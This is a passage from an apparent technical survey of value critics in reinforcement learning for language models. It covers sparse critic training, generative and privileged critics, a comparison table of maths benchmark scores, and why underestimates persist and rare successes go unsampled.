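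Li, Yan and colleagues instead train the critic at only three points in each answer (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through), plus a fourth near the end of long answers. This reduced the error in the shape of its estimates by 11% to 36%, depending on the point. The placement of the points mattered, since three random points did slightly worse than training on every token.

A third approach lets the critic reason before it estimates a value. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict how often Qwen3-8B-Base would succeed. Larger critics were not reliably better. Shan and colleagues use complexity theory to argue that some value functions may need more sequential computation than a network can do in one pass.

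Their generative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It picked the best of eight possible continuations 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. Using it takes about 2.1 times the computing resources for each round of training. General ability did not make up for a lack of training on the policy's results. Even when told about the policy, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, while the trained critic, with 8 billion parameters, had 0.051. A value depends on which model will finish the answer, so a critic that can solve the problem may still misjudge a weaker model's chances.

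The table compares average scores on maths benchmarks. Each study chose its own benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Model | Ordinary critic | Group average | Proposed critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Start Classifying* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.88 | 16.00 | 18.74 |
| Li, Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Li, Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
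| Shan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.39 | 50.22 | 51.90 |

In every row, the ordinary critic does about as well as the group average, as expected if it mostly predicts that average.

A remedy can improve scores without working for the proposed reason. Wang and colleagues build each value from a running total of changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The method raised scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. But in a controlled test with a fixed policy, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. Such a small improvement seems unlikely to explain the whole gain in scores.

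Privileged critics receive information that the policy doesn't, such as the correct answer. This adds no bias to the update as long as the information doesn't depend on the token being evaluated, given the text before it. The critic can therefore use a fixed reference solution, or other answers to the same prompt and their rewards, but not the outcome of the current answer.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested this on a model with 4 billion parameters in four experiments covering reasoning puzzles, predicting the behaviour of programs, and Sudoku. The privileged critic did best in all four, with the largest gain in Sudoku, where it was given the solved grid. An ordinary critic did worse than a group average on Sudoku. Each experiment had only two or three runs per method, and the comparison with group averages does not account for the extra computation a critic requires.

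Because a critic may be inaccurate, especially early in training, they also propose mixing its estimate with a group average:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other answers + ρ × critic's estimate

The weight ρ starts at 0 and moves to the value that would have best predicted earlier rewards. The mixture beat the ordinary critic in all four tests, but in Sudoku the group average alone did better than the mixture.

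The studies agree that ordinary critics judge intermediate steps poorly. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of a single pass, while *Privy to the Foil* (2026) attributes it to missing information and reports that much smaller critics do well when they have that information. Both could be right, since a critic that sees the solution has less to work out. However, Li, Yan and colleagues improved a single-pass critic without giving it new information, so neither explanation can be complete.

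Others point to details of training. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, trace instability to discarding answers that hit the length limit and to letting prompts with very noisy rewards dominate the critic's updates. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines several fixes, including keeping predictions within the possible range of rewards. With one answer per prompt, the resulting method matches or beats group averages, and the paper concludes that the critic is "not an inherent weakness". No study has tested all these explanations against each other on the same model and tasks.

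### Sampling and successes that never occur

Underestimates outlast overestimates when an agent chooses actions by their estimated values, but a language model samples from its own probabilities. If an unfinished answer's true value is 0.1, the model will write similar text about as often in the next batch whether the critic estimates 0.4 or 0.01, and the results can correct either error. The critic's targets also don't take a maximum over actions, so maximization bias can't explain why critics overrate likely failures. If the target is the final reward, errors spread only through shared parameters, not through bootstrapping.

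With bootstrapped advantages, underestimates are again harder to correct than overestimates. If the critic underestimates the value of the text that follows a token, training makes that token less likely, and the critic is then trained on fewer of the results that would correct it. An overestimate makes the token more likely, which produces more evidence against the estimate. That evidence has to come from real rewards. When *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a critic and used its estimates as the only reward, the policy at first did better than ordinary PPO but then lost the gain. One plausible reason is that the policy learned to exploit overestimates that could no longer be corrected.

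The policy can also drop a good step through bad luck, even if the critic is accurate. Suppose a model takes an unusual approach in 1% of its answers and succeeds with it 30% of the time, compared with 10% otherwise. In a batch of 100 answers, it tries the approach once on average, and that attempt fails 70% of the time. After a failure, the model tries the approach less often. This resembles the hot stove effect but is more gradual, because the model never completely stops trying the approach.

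A model may never produce a correct answer to some problems during training. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average and makes 800 attempts, there is a 92% chance that all of them fail. The expected update still favours the right answer, but it includes successes that the model never samples. When every attempt fails, using the group's average reward as the baseline makes every advantage zero. If a critic instead estimates the value of those answers at 0.4, every token gets an advantage of −0.4, which discourages whatever the model wrote without favouring a better answer.

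A critic trained on the same failures can't provide the missing evidence. A critic given the reference solution might detect a step that raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. But at λ = 1, no token in a failed answer can get a positive advantage if the critic's estimates stay between 0 and 1. Rewarding that step in a failed answer requires bootstrapping, which can introduce bias if the critic is wrong.
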